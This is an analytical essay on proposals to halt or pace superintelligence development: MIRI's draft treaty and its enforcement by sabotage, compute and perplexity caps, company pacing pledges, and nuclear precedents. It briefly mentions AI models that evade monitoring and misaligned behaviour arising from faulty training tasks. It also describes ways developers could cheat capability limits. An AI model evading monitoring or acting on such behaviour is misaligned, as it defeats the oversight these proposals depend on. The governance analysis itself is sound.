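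Penalties would start with sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not keep territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack only afterwards. This resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, but the written rules should reduce the danger that a state mistakes a limited strike for the start of a wider war. The rules would matter most if the target were a small country. If it were the United States or China, the attacker would be relying on a nuclear power to keep its promise not to retaliate.

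A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines, and it could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. A country that broke the rules could move much faster. At the efficiency assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 run in 12 days. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would extend this to perhaps a decade. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because they believe monitoring would give enough warning, and because people benefit from existing AI.

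The draft leaves out stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's computing clusters. These would make it possible to punish a nuclear power without bombing it. But each country would have to let its main rival shut down a growing part of its economy, and attackers might find a way to use the switches too.

### Looser limits and different partners

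In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and the speed at which any AI system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Inspectors would need to watch only the largest data centres, and companies could keep most of their business. But the training cap would have allowed all the models McCandlish described, with more than a tenfold margin. It already permits what MIRI's limit would permit after more than six years of threefold annual progress. The limit on running speed, however, would restrict the use of finished models for research at enormous scale, which the MIRI draft mostly leaves alone.

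Governments could instead pool their efforts in one international project and ban superintelligence work everywhere else. The project could take as long as it needed for safety, because it would have no legal competitors. It could also study the most advanced systems directly, which a complete halt would prevent. However, governments would still have to track chips to stop outsiders, and a single theft could expose everything the project's members had learned. The members would also have to agree on who controls the result. Scher and colleagues reject such a project for now, because an international body would know no better than a company how to align a superintelligence. They accept a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt.

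A narrower bargain among the great powers would let each continue its own work while keeping dangerous AI from everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine such non-proliferation with their theory of deterrence. This bargain is probably the easiest to reach, since neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have a tool for making biological weapons. Both would have to stop their companies from releasing such a tool as open weights. The MIRI draft suggests shared standards for open models as a step they could take now. The bargain would lengthen the time before small groups could misuse dangerous AI, but it would do nothing to prevent a race between the powers or an accident in one of their laboratories.

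### Pacing by agreement among companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he still expects progress to seem fast. Later that month OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports, with the United States taking the lead. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient.

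Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed days earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if eight tokens were equally likely, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

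Perplexity measures the result of training rather than the compute used, so a limit on it does not weaken as algorithms improve. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure. A developer can also check perplexity during pretraining and stop at the limit.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees three drawbacks to using loss as the measure, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes in detail. One is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining, when developers train it by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but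 Anthropic scores their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more trial-and-error training, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty tasks in this kind of training contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

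*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, yet it could still be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, but the three researchers, from the AI Futures Project, expect subtler ones and want technical auditors to examine the training methods and data. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for a company to build a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone.

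They support the limit anyway, because it would gain some time and companies could improve it later. Their main reservation is that unused progress would build up, as Bostrom feared it would during a pause, and that someone could steal it. So even with a different measure, they want to restrict algorithmic progress as well, the same conclusion that Scher and colleagues reached from the erosion of compute limits.

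The companies' proposals would bind only the developers that adopt them. If the American leaders slowed down and Moonshot and Zhipu did not, the window would shrink. Outsiders would also need access to unreleased models, because Anthropic's new figures include three internal models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the philosopher of education Downes (2026) dismissed OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the proposal names a measurable quantity, but the complaint will remain fair until somebody sets a number and decides who enforces it.

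### Objections to a halt

A halt would require a great deal of surveillance, which governments could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Such controls also have precedent, since governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. The comparison with a race is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. But the draft treaty also concentrates power, since its Executive Council can amend it without other members' consent. Countries outside the Council would accept inspections and research bans under rules that the United States and China could rewrite.

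People could also lose very large benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The draft would keep existing models in service and allow specialised medical ones, but rule out the stronger general models he has in mind. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, a level of risk no other industry would tolerate. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or who gives great weight to people who will die of curable diseases during the halt, could reasonably disagree.

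Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep compute limits from eroding, and they promise to keep the ban as narrow as possible. The halt is supposed to give alignment researchers time, yet it would confine them to models no stronger than today's. If Bostrom is right that safety improves fastest once researchers can study the real system, they would achieve little in some of those decades. Scher and colleagues would still prefer slow progress to learning on a system that might kill everyone.

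They admit that the political will does not exist, but expect that leaders would find it if they understood the danger. They propose to begin with hotlines, shared information about large data centres and trial inspections, and to add limits later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September 2026 essay, but doubts that an industry racing for market share should police itself. Amodei proposed principles for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Support from rival executives for slowing down is new and valuable, but it is much less than two governments agreeing to open their data centres to each other.

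### The nuclear record

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an agreement of this kind can work for decades. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, and historians generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Even rivals have accepted intrusive checks. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors watch their missile factories and weigh the vehicles that left them.

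The treaty also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too, despite sanctions. Several states used force. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

The world survived those failures, but a single failure might end a ban on superintelligence. Suppose somebody seriously tries to build it every two years and the coalition stops 95 per cent of attempts. Over twenty years, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 40 per cent. If the coalition stops 99 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent.

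Chips, like uranium, are scarce, physical and difficult to make, and their supply may be even easier to control because one company makes the essential machines. But someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the nuclear material. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Companies also earn money from AI chips every day, while nuclear weapons have no commercial use. Finally, the NPT let five powers keep their weapons, but the MIRI draft would require the two leading countries to give up their own AI projects. This is fairer to other countries but demands far more of the two whose consent matters most.

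The biggest difference from nuclear arms control is that the material needed for a bomb has changed little, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Nuclear negotiators could move slowly. In 1963 they banned only the tests they could reliably detect and left underground ones for later, and the treaty that first cut the superpowers' long-range arsenals took nine years of intermittent talks. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years.
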